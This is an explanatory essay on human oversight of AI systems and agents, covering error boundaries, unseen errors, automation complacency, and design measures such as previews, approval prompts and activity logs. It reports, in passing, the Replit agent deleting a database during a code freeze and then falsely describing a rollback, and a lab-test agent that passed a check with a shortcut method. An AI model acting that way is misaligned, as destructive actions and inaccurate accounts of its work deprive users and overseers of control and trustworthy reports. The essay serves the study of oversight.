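Woods and Sarter quote a 1995 joke that defines an agent as a program so confusing to use that people have to treat it like a quirky but powerful person. Current AI agents are easier to instruct because they accept ordinary language, but their behaviour is harder to describe as a state machine. The same request can produce different actions, an agent's response may depend on anything earlier in the conversation, and nobody can list all the "modes" a language model might have.

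The software around the model usually has a manageable number of states. An agent may be running or paused, and it may have permission to read files, change them or spend money. These permissions can still surprise users. For example, someone who chooses "Ask first" in a shopping agent may expect to approve each purchase, but one approval might cover every purchase until the session ends.

| Event | What the software allows | What the user expects |
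|---|---|---|
| The user selects "Ask first" | No purchases without approval | The same |
| The user approves an order for printer paper | All purchases in this session | Only this purchase |
| The agent buys the paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent also buys toner | Allowed | Another request for approval |

The two models diverge when the user approves the paper, but the first purchase fits both. The user may not notice the difference until the toner appears on a bank statement.

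The Replit case involved a similar mismatch. Lemkin thought the agent couldn't change the database during a code freeze, but the product had no code-freeze state. Comparing his mental model with a model of how the product worked would have revealed the problem before the agent deleted anything.

An analyst can find such conflicts without predicting how the language model will choose its actions. Rushby deliberately leaves out some constraints, so that his state machine can do more than the real system. If the state machine covers everything the real system can do and can never break a safety rule, the real system can't break that rule either. For an agent, the analyst can assume that the language model might attempt any action its tools permit at any moment, and then check whether the agent could spend money without approval.

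This works for rules the software enforces, but it can't show whether the agent will choose the right paper. It also fails if the analyst overlooks a tool, such as a web browser where the user is already logged in to a shop.

To find other surprises, developers have to test the agent on sample tasks, which can't cover every case. If an agent does something surprising in one task out of 1,000, then 100 independent tests have only a

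1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

chance of revealing it. Developers would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. After an update, they would have to repeat the tests, because the old results describe the old version.

### Why a surprise doesn't reveal its cause

A surprise is a cue that the system and the user's mental model disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong or why. In the simulator incident, the captain noticed the problem as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The altitude limit had armed, but the automatic mode change had then disarmed it. He detected the error in time to level off but misunderstood its cause. Next time, he might have tried to prevent it by checking the limit at the start of the climb, when it would have looked fine.

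The father who wakes up cold could likewise blame the boiler or suspect someone turned down the heating. If the thermostat shows "Schedule", he can see which mode it is in but not how it got there. An entry such as "Hold cancelled at 19:00 because everyone left" would answer one of the questions pilots asked.

Drivers can also mistake their own actions for a fault in the car. If a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, the surge could feel the same as one caused by faulty software. In 2026 NHTSA denied a petition about sudden unintended acceleration in Teslas. The petitioner argued that differences between the controls of Teslas and petrol cars encouraged drivers to press the wrong pedal, but NHTSA found that the conditions described in the petition didn't indicate a safety defect.

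## What people learn from the errors they see

Anyone who has used a translation app for a few weeks has some idea of when to trust it. The app may translate menus well but mistranslate idioms, so the user relies on it in restaurants and double-checks a joke before sending it. These expectations are part of the user's mental model of the app, and the user can revise them after each error they see. The user only needs to know which requests tend to go wrong, not how the app works.

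Researchers use the term *error boundary* for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. People can learn some boundaries much more easily than others.

### A game with an unreliable assistant

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play an assembly-line game to find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn. An assistant called Marvin labelled each passing object as defective or not. Workers could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "Compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. They then saw the result.

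The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn when to trust Marvin. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting his label pays on average when

4 × (1 − p) > 16 × p

which means that p has to be below 20%.

One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to reject Marvin's labels for small red circles, but kept accepting its wrong labels for small blue ones. After learning to reject those too, she made another mistake on a red one before she worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

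Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because each failure had more possible explanations.

Workers also chose better when Marvin's errors were consistent. If Marvin failed on only one kind of object, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100%, even when it sometimes got that kind right. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of one kind of object and 15% of all the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

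The payments may explain part of that last result. With a 15% chance of an error, accepting a label earned only 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to work out where to trust Marvin. Bansal and colleagues also started with only 25 workers per version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, to remove people who weren't really trying. This exclusion probably made learning look easier than it was.

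Research on this question is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Suppose a doctor uses an AI system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor now trusts the system for the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

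This example comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which used the same game to test such updates. Workers labelled 150 objects, and for those who got an update, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some workers, the update only removed errors, while for others it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Workers whose update introduced new errors did worse than workers who got no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Updates that only removed errors improved the results.

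For example, suppose that in a simplified version of the game, 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares and the old Marvin mislabels only those. A worker who has learned this computes the blue squares and accepts Marvin's labels for the rest.

| Version | Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Earnings if the worker keeps the old rule | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | All 20 blue squares | $3.20 | Not applicable |
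| Compatible update | 15 of the blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Incompatible update | 15 other objects | $0.20 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, the worker accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones, and the penalties wipe out nearly all the earnings. The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

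The compatible update in the table scores 100%, and the incompatible one scores 65 ÷ 80, or about 81%.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a high compatibility score. The researchers trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions. One model, which predicted deaths in hospital, became more accurate but had a compatibility score of only 40%. Five other comparisons, including models for credit risk and reoffending, scored between 53% and 76%. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a much bigger change than most product updates, so these scores may be unusually low.

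Developers can raise compatibility by penalizing the new model during training whenever it gets an example wrong that the old one got right. In the researchers' tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility could reduce it more.

Both papers are from 2019 and concern simple systems that choose between two labels. The compatibility score is harder to apply to a chatbot, because someone first has to decide which of its open-ended answers count as right.

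### How unseen errors distort the estimate

Marvin's players got feedback after every decision. Users of everyday products see only some of the AI's errors, so they can learn the wrong lesson even if they reason carefully.

Suppose a system errs in 10 of 100 uses and the user sees 2 of those errors. The user starts by considering every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. They then count every use without a visible error as a success, so they record 2 errors and 98 successes.

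If the true error rate were p, the chance of this record would be proportional to

p² × (1 − p)⁹⁸

The user's estimate is the average of all possible values of p, weighted by this chance. For a uniform prior, the average works out as

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) ÷ (uses + 2) = 3 ÷ 102 ≈ 2.9%

If the user had seen all 10 errors, the estimate would have been 11 ÷ 102, or about 10.8%.

The user would also be too confident. By the same reasoning, the user would conclude that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is between about 0.6% and 7%, but the true rate is 10%. Using the system for longer doesn't help. After 1,000 uses with 100 errors, of which the user saw 20, the estimate would be 2.1% and the user would be even more certain of it.

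A user who knew that they saw only one error in five could correct their estimate of the error rate by dividing the 2% they saw by 0.2, which gives 10%. But people can't count the errors they miss, so they would have to get the one-in-five figure from the developer or from a study.

The user could instead treat unchecked outputs as unknown and thoroughly check a random sample. If they checked 50 outputs and found 5 errors, the estimate would be 6 ÷ 52, or about 11.5%. The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious outputs would make the system look worse than it is. Even a thorough check won't find errors that the user can't recognise.

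Unseen errors also distort the user's idea of where a system fails. Suppose the translation app's 10 errors were 2 garbled idioms and 8 wrong departure times. The user notices the idioms but not the times, which all look plausible, so they learn to distrust the app on idioms and rely on it for departure times.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A note that the app often gets times wrong would give this user information she can't get from her own experience.

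### Stall Catchers players and their AI assistant

Even when people see a system's errors, they may not recognise the pattern. In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 players a simulated AI assistant that judged 75% of the clips correctly.

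The assistant came in three versions. The first missed stalls as often as it reported stalls that weren't there. In the second, nine out of ten errors were missed stalls, and in the third, nine out of ten were false reports. Players first judged 40 clips with the assistant's advice and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged 40 more without seeing the answers.

Afterwards, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. Two versions of the assistant made one kind of error more often than the other. Of the 33 players who had one of these versions and answered a follow-up question, 21 thought it made both kinds equally often, nine correctly identified the more common kind, and three chose the less common kind.

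The players were busy judging clips, but one who tallied the errors in the first 40 would have had good reason to suspect that one kind was more common. If the two kinds were equally likely, at least nine out of ten errors would be of the same kind only about 2% of the time.

The assistant still raised players' average accuracy from 66% to 73%. They agreed with about 52% of the wrong recommendations from the version that mostly missed stalls, but only 32% from the version that mostly reported false ones. Some players said that when the assistant reported a stall, they watched the clip again to find it. An answer of "flowing" gave them nothing specific to look for. The players were also already better at recognising flowing vessels, which probably helped them reject false stalls.

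### Older adults with a voice assistant at home

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. The participants were 66 to 94 years old. A custom device recorded each exchange with Alexa and the ten seconds after it, so the researchers could hear how people reacted.

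Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 (24.8%) contained an error. The weekly error rate stayed between 20% and 30%, with no clear improvement, and participants didn't get noticeably better at recovering from errors. They most often repeated the request, and only about a quarter of errors were resolved on the next attempt.

This wasn't mainly because participants missed the errors. Judging from what they said or did next, they recognised about 80% of the breakdowns. However, the study's error categories didn't include false answers to questions Alexa understood, which would be much harder to notice.

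People often recognised a breakdown without learning what to do differently. Of the 88 failed exchanges about reminders, 69 happened when someone tried to stop a ringing reminder. People would say "Thank you" or "I got it", as they might to another person, but Alexa typically responded only to commands such as "Stop". When one participant told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, it replied that it didn't know that, so she learned that the phrase had failed but not which phrase would work.

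Alexa started the repair in less than 5% of errors, for example by asking for missing information. These attempts succeeded more often than the participants' own. Some users blame themselves for a failure, and they might also benefit from a reply that states what the assistant needs.

People may have learned from the errors even though the error rate stayed steady. They may have tried harder requests as they got used to the speaker, and some failures came from Alexa's limitations, which practice couldn't fix. Four weeks is also too short to show whether such misunderstandings would persist for years.

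### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Current AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*. For example, a chatbot that can summarise a long document may miscount the letters in a common word. This unevenness makes it harder for people to predict the next error from the last one.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such errors in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses in advance. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

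Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. Those who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price paid that price and received 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. A lower bid meant they were less willing to rely on the tool.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lead to lower bids | Supported: 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on simple diagrams lower bids more than errors on complex ones | Not supported: 23 and 25 cents, not a significant difference |
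| This difference is larger after several errors than after one | Not supported |
| Three errors on simple diagrams lower bids at least as much as five on complex ones | Supported |
| One error on a simple diagram lowers bids at least as much as three on complex ones | Not supported |

The researchers allowed a margin of 5 cents for the last two hypotheses. Two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the fourth hypothesis could hold even if the difficulty of the diagram made no difference. The fourth hypothesis therefore doesn't contradict the second result.

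Additional errors lowered bids only modestly. If participants had expected the same success rates they had just seen, the chance to use the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants may reasonably have expected different results because they had to write their own instructions for the tool.

The average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who saw it fail on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Other participants may already have expected AI to make odd mistakes.

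### When people abandon a system and when they rely on it too much

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. According to Inkpen and colleagues, the three researchers found this even when people had noticed that the algorithm made better forecasts than a person. But people also follow wrong advice, as the pilots did when they shut off an engine in response to a false alert.

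The Stall Catchers players did both. This table groups them by their accuracy without the assistant.

| Accuracy without the assistant | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low (51% on average) | 23% | 64% |
| Medium (68%) | 23% | 40% |
| High (88%) | 9% | 20% |

Accepting wrong advice isn't always overreliance, because a player might have made the same mistake alone. The weakest players were wrong 49% of the time without help, so they would have agreed with roughly half of the wrong advice anyway. The other 15 percentage points of their agreement better indicate the assistant's influence. For the other two groups, that figure is about 8 points.

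Whether people see an AI's errors is one thing that separates aversion from overreliance. After the round in which players saw the right answers, they rated the assistant's performance at 2.45 out of 5 and their own at 3.19. After the round without answers, they rated the assistant at 3.32 and themselves at 3.06, although the assistant was still right 75% of the time. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so the assistant's higher rating could also have come from players getting used to it.

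How people judge AI advice also depends on their own expertise. Inkpen and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated advice on chest X-rays as worse when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Experts can rely on their own judgement, while a beginner may have nothing better than the advice.

People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can correct its output. Someone may therefore keep using a writing assistant that makes frequent mistakes, because they can edit each sentence, but stop using an agent after it makes one bad purchase.

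These differences suggest that people will be quicker to turn off autocorrect than a spam filter, even if the filter's errors do them more harm. Turning off a system after an error is a mistake only if the alternative is worse, and people who see few of the system's errors can't reliably judge whether it is.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

Users can also learn from errors that other people see. In 2021 Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein introduced the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for the way ordinary users find, discuss and test harmful behaviour in the products they use.

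A well-known example is the software Twitter used in 2020 to choose which part of a large photo to show in the preview. That September, a white user named Colin Madland posted screenshots of a video call with a Black colleague, and the preview showed Madland but not the colleague. Other users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In one widely shared test with photos of the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, the preview showed McConnell even after the user swapped their positions.

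A single user would have been unlikely to discover a small bias this way. If the software chose the white face in 54% of pairs, a user would need to test about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Thousands of users together can quickly test that many.

But nobody could tell from the posts how often the software favoured white faces, because people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. Suppose 1,000 people each tested five pairs on software that chose at random. About 31 of them would see it choose the white face all five times. If only those 31 posted their results, the software would appear to choose the white face every time.

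People also couldn't establish the cause from the posts. Two photos can differ in brightness, background and facial expression as well as in skin colour, and few users controlled for all of these. Twitter said its tests before launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. In 2021 it published a larger analysis, which found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people and 8% in favour of women over men. It also began showing standard-sized photos uncropped in its mobile apps.

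The users' posts drew attention to a real problem, but measuring it took a systematic test. Users could investigate the cropping because anyone could swap two faces in an image, upload it again and see the result. Facebook users can't test their feed this way, because they can't rerun it with only a friend's name changed.

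## Human oversight and designs that make errors observable

Twitter's users could show that the cropping software favoured some faces, but only Twitter could change it. Human oversight is a person's ability to follow what a system does, intervene, and reverse the result, so noticing errors is not enough. It requires information, competence, time, authority and a way to undo what went wrong. The table compares an operator in the control room of a chemical plant with someone at home whose AI agent does the shopping.

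| Requirement | Control-room operator | Consumer with a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Instruments, alarms and target values | A chat window and the agent's own summary |
| Competence | Training and practice on a simulator | Whatever they have picked up from using it |
| Time | A paid shift | A few minutes between other things |
| Authority | Can shut down the process or call a supervisor | Can stop the agent but not change how it works |
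| Reversal | Shutdown procedures, though a leak is permanent | Returns and refunds, if the shop allows them |

The consumer is worse off in every row except perhaps the last, where they can return a wrong kettle to the shop. A strength in one row doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a stop button doesn't help someone who doesn't know the agent is about to place an order.

### Why trained operators also struggle

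Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has spent months only watching may have become inexperienced again. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge says that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this.

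Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people watching a display where little happened couldn't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

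A more basic problem is that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer considers more factors and decides faster than the operator can, the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Similarly, someone who uses a navigation app because they don't know the city can only judge whether the route seems acceptable.

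Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a boiler is slowly losing power. The thermostat runs it for longer each day, so the rooms stay at 20°C until a freezing night when the boiler can't keep up. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and recommended showing operators the target values. She wrote that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

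### The automation conundrum

Forty years later, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley returned to Bainbridge's paper in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She describes what she calls the *automation conundrum*, an idea she had set out in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more functions a system automates, and the more reliably it performs them, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Researchers say that overseers in this position are *out of the loop*.

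Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation or working with it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

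People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, because Autopilot gives drivers more chance to look around, but they may not use it. Endsley thinks awareness becomes more variable and drivers can't tell when it is low.

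The conundrum is still disputed. Its supporters also speak of the *lumberjack effect*, named for the way taller trees fall harder. The effect comes from a meta-analysis in which more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when systems went from analysing information to selecting actions, which is the step from a chatbot to an agent.

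In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and didn't find the predicted trade-offs. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested the effect. Research on cars is also inconclusive, according to *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. In one online study, unreliable automation made people more willing to take over, but that doesn't mean they would do it well.

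A more reliable product can be safer even if the conundrum is real. Suppose a new version fails a tenth as often as the old one, and its users catch none of the failures. More failures would get past them than before only if they used to catch over 90%. A skilled operator might have caught that many. Most of the consumers in the studies of speech and object recognition caught around half or fewer, so fewer failures would get past them with the new version, though each one would take them by surprise.

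### Auditing, monitoring and steering agents

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examine what happens when people have to oversee AI agents. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

The "fallacy" is the belief that a system is under control because a person is in the loop. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and can control it. Most of the products they looked at emphasised ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglected knowledge and observation. They also examine three ways of overseeing an agent, each of which has a weakness.

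*Auditing* means reviewing the work afterwards. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results. Its answer was close enough to pass the automatic check, but the scientists who reviewed its steps found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group.

For example, if five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, the average is 5, so an agent that looks only at the middle fly gets the right answer. If it had picked the first fly, its answer would have been 1. Similarly, a travel agent program that searches only one airline may find the cheapest flight this week and miss it the next. The user can't tell from a correct result that the program searched only one airline.

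*Monitoring* means following the work while it happens. The project's lead researcher could quickly check an analysis of how flies walk by looking at a graph of the left and right front legs' positions. Those legs alternate, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But some mistakes don't show up on the graph. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that confuses the two conventions can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

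Passi and Singh conclude that developers should display the few cues that would reveal a serious problem, rather than everything the agent does. The graph is a good example of such a cue, but the laboratory team didn't watch its agents continuously, so the case doesn't show whether people could catch errors this way while an agent was running.

*Steering* means setting limits and giving instructions beforehand. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to specify. A short prompt made the agent fill gaps with its own assumptions, while a long one could supply so much of the solution that success was no longer good evidence of the agent's ability. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to "find me a room in Lisbon" leaves almost everything open, but listing every preference could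 take longer than booking the room themselves.

The report is based on fieldwork and interviews rather than tests of how well users catch errors. The scientists had more expertise than most consumers, and their job was to find mistakes. If they found agents difficult to oversee, a person at home will probably find it harder. But scientists can't accept a right answer reached by the wrong method, whereas a shopper who gets a good kettle at a good price may not care how the agent found it.

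### Seven design measures

Designers can give users some of the information and control they lack. The table shows the stage where each measure mainly helps, along with its drawbacks.

| Measure | Stage it mainly helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty display | Detection | False alarms, and false reassurance where nothing is marked |
| Source link | Perception | Time to open and read the source |
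| Review folder | Detection | Regular checking |
| Activity log | Understanding | Long records that few people read |
| Approval prompt | Detection, before the action | Interruptions |
| Preview | Detection and perception, before the action | A delay, and the work of reading it |
| Undo | None, but it limits the harm | Storage, and a delay before actions become final |

An *uncertainty display* marks the parts of an output that the system is least sure of. In Nowrin and Vertanen's speech experiment, a voice that slowed down for uncertain words didn't do significantly better than one at normal speed. Glassman and colleagues warn that a system's estimates of its own uncertainty can be badly calibrated and don't protect users when the system is confidently wrong.

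Marking possible errors can be worse than marking none if the software misses too many. Suppose a transcript contains ten errors, and a reader would catch three without markings. With markings, the reader catches 90% of the marked errors but only 10% of the others, because unmarked text looks safe. The reader then catches 5.8 errors on average if the software marks six of them, but only 2.6 if it marks two.

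A *source link* gives users something to compare an answer with, but they have to open it. When Glassman followed the link in her search about twins, the browser jumped to the quoted passage and highlighted it, which helped her notice the missing context nearby. But she would have had to read the whole page to find anything relevant further away. The source also may not support the answer, as the broadcasters' audit of AI assistants found.

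A *review folder*, such as the spam folder, makes hidden decisions observable to people who look. Designers could reduce the work of looking by putting the filter's least certain decisions first. If 90% of the misfiled messages in a folder of 300 were among the top 30, a user could find them by reading a tenth of the list. The mistakes the filter was most confident about would still be at the bottom.

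An *activity log* can help a user find out why an error happened, but only if it is short enough to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take a user half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

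They also warn against asking the agent to explain itself instead, because its explanations are often incomplete or wrong. The Replit agent's false claim about the rollback is a good reason to record what the software did separately from what the model writes about it.

A *preview* shows the result of an action before the system carries it out. For example, a file-tidying agent could list the folders it is about to delete. Glassman and colleagues cite an experiment in which users could adjust a film recommender and see which films each change added or removed. Users significantly preferred the results they got with these controls, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors. A preview of an agent's plan is less reliable than a preview of an action, because agents often change their plans as they work.

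*AI Mismatches* contrasts two companies' use of language models to produce text. At the language-learning company Duolingo, education experts often picked the best three of ten generated sentences and turned them into lessons. The technology website Gizmodo published a bot's articles without human review, and the articles were often full of factual errors. The products differ too much for the comparison to be a fair test of human review, but Duolingo's process benefits from reviewers who know the subject and can reject a bad sentence very quickly.

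*Undo* reduces the harm from errors that people notice late, though it doesn't help them notice or understand those errors. Users need to know it exists, and it has to remain available for as long as they typically need to find the problem. An email program that lets a sender recall a message for 30 seconds will help someone who spots the wrong name at once, but not someone who finds out from the recipient's reply.

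### Alert fatigue and routine approval

*Approval prompts* ask the user for permission before the system acts, so in principle they can prevent any harm. When OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it promised that the agent would request permission before consequential actions and told users they were "always in control". Passi and Singh point out that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a clear account of what the agent has done. Without that account, users may have no good basis for approving or refusing.

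People also stop reading prompts when the right answer is nearly always yes. The same thing happens with warnings, where it is known as *alert fatigue*. *AI Mismatches* gives the example of a model by the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised so many false alarms that hospital staff suffered from alert fatigue. Bainbridge had already warned that many flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them.

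An agent that asks for approval less often can make each prompt more useful. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week, four of which can't be undone, and its user will carefully read only ten prompts. If the agent asks about every action and the user picks ten prompts at random, they have a 5% chance of reading the prompt for any particular irreversible action. If it asks only about the four irreversible actions, the user can read every prompt. This works only if the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. It may treat forwarding an email as trivial, for example, even though the user can't undo the mistake if the email reaches the wrong person.

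A record of approvals is weak evidence of how carefully users oversee an agent. If users approve 99.5% of requests, the agent may be very good or the users may be clicking without reading. A developer could find out by occasionally planting a harmless but clearly wrong request, such as an order for 40 kettles that never reaches a shop. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The test requests would therefore have to be rare, and the developer should tell users about them.

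Another approach is to make approval take some thought. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes "friction roles", which deliberately slow people down. For example, a judge might have to write down their reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. A shopping agent could ask the user to type the maximum price before it shows its results. This takes longer than pressing "OK", so it makes sense only for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

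### Fading words instead of removing them

Glassman and colleagues present an alternative to AI summaries that lets readers see what a summary would leave out. The method, called *grammar-preserving text saliency modulation*, displays the whole document but prints less important words in lighter shades of grey.

A language model first removes words from a sentence while keeping its main meaning and leaving it grammatical. It then shortens the result in the same way, and so on. The words it removes first get the lightest shade, and the words that remain at the end are black. Here is how it might treat a message from a clinic:

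| Round | What remains |
|---|---|
| Original | The clinic can see you on Tuesday at 2:30, provided that you bring your referral letter. |
| 1 | The clinic can see you on Tuesday at 2:30, provided you bring your letter. |
| 2 | The clinic can see you on Tuesday at 2:30. |
| 3 | The clinic can see you. |

An ordinary summary might stop after round 2, and the patient would arrive without the letter. With the shading, the condition stays visible in grey. An earlier version let readers hide the faintest words, but Glassman and colleagues consider this a step backwards, because readers can't object to the removal of words they don't see.

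In user studies, people answered comprehension questions more accurately and in less time with this shading than with normal text or earlier kinds of shading. Those comparisons don't show how readers would do with an AI summary. A hurried patient could skip the grey words, so an omission that the shading makes observable may still go unnoticed. The method also saves less time than a summary because a 40-page document stays the same length.

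### Placing products in the AI Mismatches matrix

*AI Mismatches* presents seven planning grids developed from 774 cases of AI use. One grid has three levels for how easy errors are to detect and three for how much effort it takes to mitigate them.

Autocorrect is among the safest cases because the writer can usually see the wrong word and retype it. A fitness tracker's step count is near the opposite extreme. The paper lists miscounted steps among the errors that are hard to detect, and users can't recount their steps afterward.

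The step counter's errors are hard to detect, but according to the paper they need neither detection nor mitigation, because users of such devices care more about patterns than exact counts. A wrong heart-rate reading on the same watch is also hard to detect, and it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to see a doctor. A team therefore has to assess each function separately, considering both how hard its errors are to detect and how serious they would be.

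The grid can also show when having to check a product's output removes the benefit of using it. *AI Mismatches* puts legal motions drafted with ChatGPT in a high-risk area because a lawyer has to verify every citation and argument, which can cancel out the time saved.

A product's position on the grid can change. Payment notifications, for example, make missed card fraud easier to detect. The grid doesn't have separate positions for different users, so a team would need to decide whose ability to detect errors it is rating. The researchers refined the grids with feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, and tried them on past cases. These tests show that the grids can describe known failures, but they don't show that teams who use them release safer products.

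### What developers must do when users can't see errors

No prompt or log will help with an error that leaves the user nothing to notice. The developer has to look for it.

*Random sampling* has to include what the system removed or left out, as Microsoft's Hotmail poll did. A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If 1% of filtered messages were genuine, a reviewer who checked 300 filtered messages would still have a 5% chance of finding no genuine ones (0.99^300). For a service that filters 10 million messages a day, 1% would be 100,000 lost messages. Somebody also has to read private mail to check the sample, so the developer needs the recipients' consent.

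*Planted test cases* show how many errors the checking process itself misses. The developer inserts some known mistakes among the outputs that reviewers examine, and then calculates

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 60 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75, so they probably missed about 15. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Developers tend to plant the kinds of error they have already thought of, which makes the estimate too low.

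*Independent audits* are a check on the developer's choice of what to measure. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so that they don't depend on the seller's goodwill after an incident. Consumers who accept standard terms can't negotiate these rights. Htin proposes that organisations using AI report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a failure was on record, other developers would have a duty to guard against it.

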